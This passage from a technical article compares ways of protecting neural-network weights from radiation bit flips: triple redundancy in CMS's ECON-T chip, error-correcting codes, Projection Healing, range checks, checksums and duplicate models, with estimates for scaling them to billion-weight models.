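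3 × 10⁶ × 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ flips per bit per second

The lower measurement gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸. An unprotected set of 12,720 bits would therefore have one flip every 17 to 22 minutes, or 11 to 14 in four hours. The rate per bit is still more than 200 billion times the one assumed earlier for server memory.

### Why the copies need refreshing

Over four hours, q comes to about 0.001, a thousand times the value in the example. If nothing repaired the copies in that time, single flips would accumulate until some bits had two. Correcting the copies m times during the period divides q by m in each interval. There are m intervals, so the total chance of failure per bit is about

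m × 3(q/m)² = 3q²/m

Correcting twice as often thus halves the risk. For 12,000 bits and q = 0.001, the results are as follows:

| Protection | Chance of a wrong bit in four hours | Chips affected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | over 99.99% | nearly all |
| Three copies, never corrected | 3.5% | 350 |
| Three copies, corrected every minute | 0.015% | 1.5 |
| Three copies, corrected every second | 0.00025% | 0.025 |

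CMS plans to install tens of thousands of these chips, so Di Guglielmo and colleagues designed the weight store to correct itself. The result of each vote is written back to all three registers, which overwrites a flipped copy before a second copy can flip. This works only while the weight store receives a clock signal, because the registers update on clock ticks. The activations use a simpler scheme without feedback because new data replaces them anyway.

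### Faults that defeat the vote

The circuit that compares the copies can itself fail. With one voter, the fault tree has four minimal cut sets: the three pairs of copies, and the voter alone. If the voter fails with probability v, the output is wrong with probability of about

v + 3q²

With q = 10⁻⁶ and v = 10⁻⁹, the voter causes more than 99% of the failures. Better copies would hardly help.

ECON-T's weight store has three voters, each feeding one of the three registers, so a wrong vote corrupts only one copy and the next round of voting repairs it. The rest of the prototype had less protection. *First test results for ECON-T and ECON-D ASICs for CMS HGCAL* (Mantilla Suarez, 2023) describes a single-voter scheme for the ECON-T prototype, while its sister chip ECON-D also had triplicate logic, resets and clocks in most of the design. Bergamin and colleagues report that the production versions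 of both chips had three voters and three clocks wherever possible.

Beam tests support the final design. The chips received about four times the particles expected over the detector's lifetime, enough to flip an individual register bit about ten times, and the researchers found no errors in the stored configuration. Flips hidden by voting can still be measured by counting the voters' corrections, as Cummings (2023) planned to do in ECON-D's tests.

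Voting fails if a single cause corrupts two of the three copies. Suppose one event flips the same bit in two copies with a probability of 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of q. The vote then fails about 300 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Strikes that affect several values at once are common in some hardware. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed AI accelerators to particle beams and found that faults hit rectangular regions instead of single bits. Copies therefore need to be physically far apart, though distance does not help if the operator loads the same wrong weight into all three registers.

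### Protecting only the sign bits

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, compared cheaper protections on six networks with about 18,000 to 70,000 INT8 weights. The networks predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of a jet engine. In the simulation, a third of particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. The table shows how much extra prediction error remained with each method, as a share of the extra error without protection:

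| Protection | Storage | Remaining error, up to 1% of bits wrong | Remaining error, up to 100% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Limits on weights and activations | 1.0× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error-correcting code on sign bits | 1.02× | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Error-correcting code on all bits | 1.125× | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Projection Healing | 1.0× | 0.76 | 0.72 |

*Medians over the six networks. Triple redundancy would need 3.0× the storage.*

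The column for up to 1% is more useful, because ECON-T would have only about 0.1% of its bits wrong after four hours even without spare copies, and a network with a third of its bits wrong is no better than an untrained one.

Coding only the sign bits achieves about 70% of the full code's benefit with an eighth of the storage. It leaves the second-highest bit unprotected, and flips in that bit cause about 32% of the damage, compared with 56% for the sign bit. Both codes can fail when one strike flips several bits in the same block.

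Projection Healing is Ma and Bloom's own method. They train the network so that each row of weights is close to a mixture of 32 fixed wave patterns. When the network runs, software checks for a weight that departs sharply from the pattern and recalculates it from the others in its row. This can repair several wrong bits in one weight, but it rarely detects a flip below the sign bit. It also needs 2 to 2.5 times the computation, even when the software repairs the stored weights only once every 256 runs. The training lowered fault-free accuracy slightly in most of the networks and raised the error by 12% in one.

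### Range checks

A range check compares each weight with the smallest and largest values its table should contain, so it needs only two stored numbers per table. In BF16, it would catch nearly every flip of the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1.

The range check did not help the INT8 networks in the comparison. Quantization usually scales the weights to fill the whole range from −127 to 127, so a weight with a flipped bit nearly always still has a permitted value. In floating-point models, a range check would miss a sign flip, a super weight that shrinks to almost zero, and every critical bit that Guo and colleagues found.

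Limits on activations catch some of the faults that a limit on weights misses, but they can reduce accuracy, as ReLU6 did in the image classifiers. A range check is therefore a reasonable first filter for floating-point models because it needs little computation, but it is weak as the only defence for any model.

### Checksums and clean copies

Checking the weights regularly against a checksum, and reloading them from a clean copy when the check fails, also protects against wrong weights that look normal. A suitable 32-bit checksum catches every single-bit flip and misses only about one in four billion random corruptions. If a bit flips in the stored checksum itself, the only consequence is an unnecessary reload.

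ECON-T could reload its weights once a second without checking them for errors. Writing them all takes less than 50 microseconds, so reloading would occupy less than 0.005% of the time. A single copy of the weights would then contain a wrong bit for about half a second every 20 minutes or so, and most such flips would do little harm. This looks like a serious alternative to triple redundancy, although the control links would have to carry the weights to tens of thousands of chips every second. A flip would also persist through about 20 million sets of readings in that half second, whereas voting masks it immediately.

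The method needs a clean copy of the weights that the same fault cannot corrupt. A damaged weight stays in use until the next check, and the method does not detect errors in calculation. If training produced a bad weight, or a bit flipped before the checksum was calculated, the wrong weight would pass every check.

### Duplicate and differently trained models

Running two identical models side by side reveals calculation errors as well as wrong weights, because fault-free copies that run in exactly the same way give the same answer. When the answers differ, two copies aren't enough to tell which is right. A third allows a majority vote, but three copies take three times the storage and computation of one.

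Differently trained models offer some protection against shared mistakes, but they also disagree when there is no fault. Suppose three classifiers are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The voting formula gives a wrong majority in only 0.7% of cases. If a flip then ruins one classifier, the vote is reliably right only when the other two are both right, or 0.95² = 90% of the time. Three identical copies start at 95% and stay there after the same fault, because the two working copies always agree. Real errors overlap, since some images are hard for every network, so the figures for the different models would be closer to 95%.

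Neither arrangement protects against a fault in a shared input or in shared code, such as the critical bits that recur in compiled networks trained on different data. Voting is even harder for language models, because two different models seldom write the same sentence. Software would have to extract and compare something simpler, such as the final number in a mathematical solution.

### Scaling up to billions of weights

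A model with 8 billion BF16 weights occupies 16 GB. The extra storage for each protection would be roughly as follows:

| Protection | Extra storage | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of every weight | 32 GB | Shared causes, voter faults |
| Error-correcting code on all bits | 2 GB | Some groups of flips in one block |
| The same code on the highest exponent bit only | 0.125 GB | Flips in any other bit |
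| Range check on each table | a few kilobytes | Flips that stay within the range |
| Checksum for each megabyte | 64 KB, plus a clean copy on disk | Calculation errors, faults between checks |

*Calculated from the size of the model. The codes use 8 check bits for every 64 data bits.*

There is enough storage for any of these methods except perhaps full copies. Checksums also stay fast for large models. If memory can deliver 2 TB per second, reading all the weights takes 8 milliseconds, so a check every minute would use about 0.01% of the memory bandwidth. Error correction and checksums work well together because the code fixes most bit flips immediately and the checksum can find those it misses.

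Selecting individual bits is much harder to scale. FKeras can calculate its scores in time proportional to the number of weights, but checking the ranking by flipping every bit would be impossible in a very large model. The largest network in the study had 459,520 bits, and an 8-billion-weight model has about 280,000 times as many. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes using methods that explain a network's decisions to choose which parameters to triplicate.

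Recent evidence from larger models is mixed. Galil and colleagues' selective protection worked far better for ResNet50 than for MobileNet-V2. Rotation has worked on INT8 language models with seven billion weights, and it does not require selecting individual bits. Projection Healing has not been tested on networks with more than about 70,000 weights. It also requires training the network for it, so an operator could not add it to an existing language model.

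An imperfect ranking is useful against random faults. If the protected bits include 95% of the critical ones, the failure rate falls by 95%, though an attacker would still need to flip only one of the remaining critical bits.
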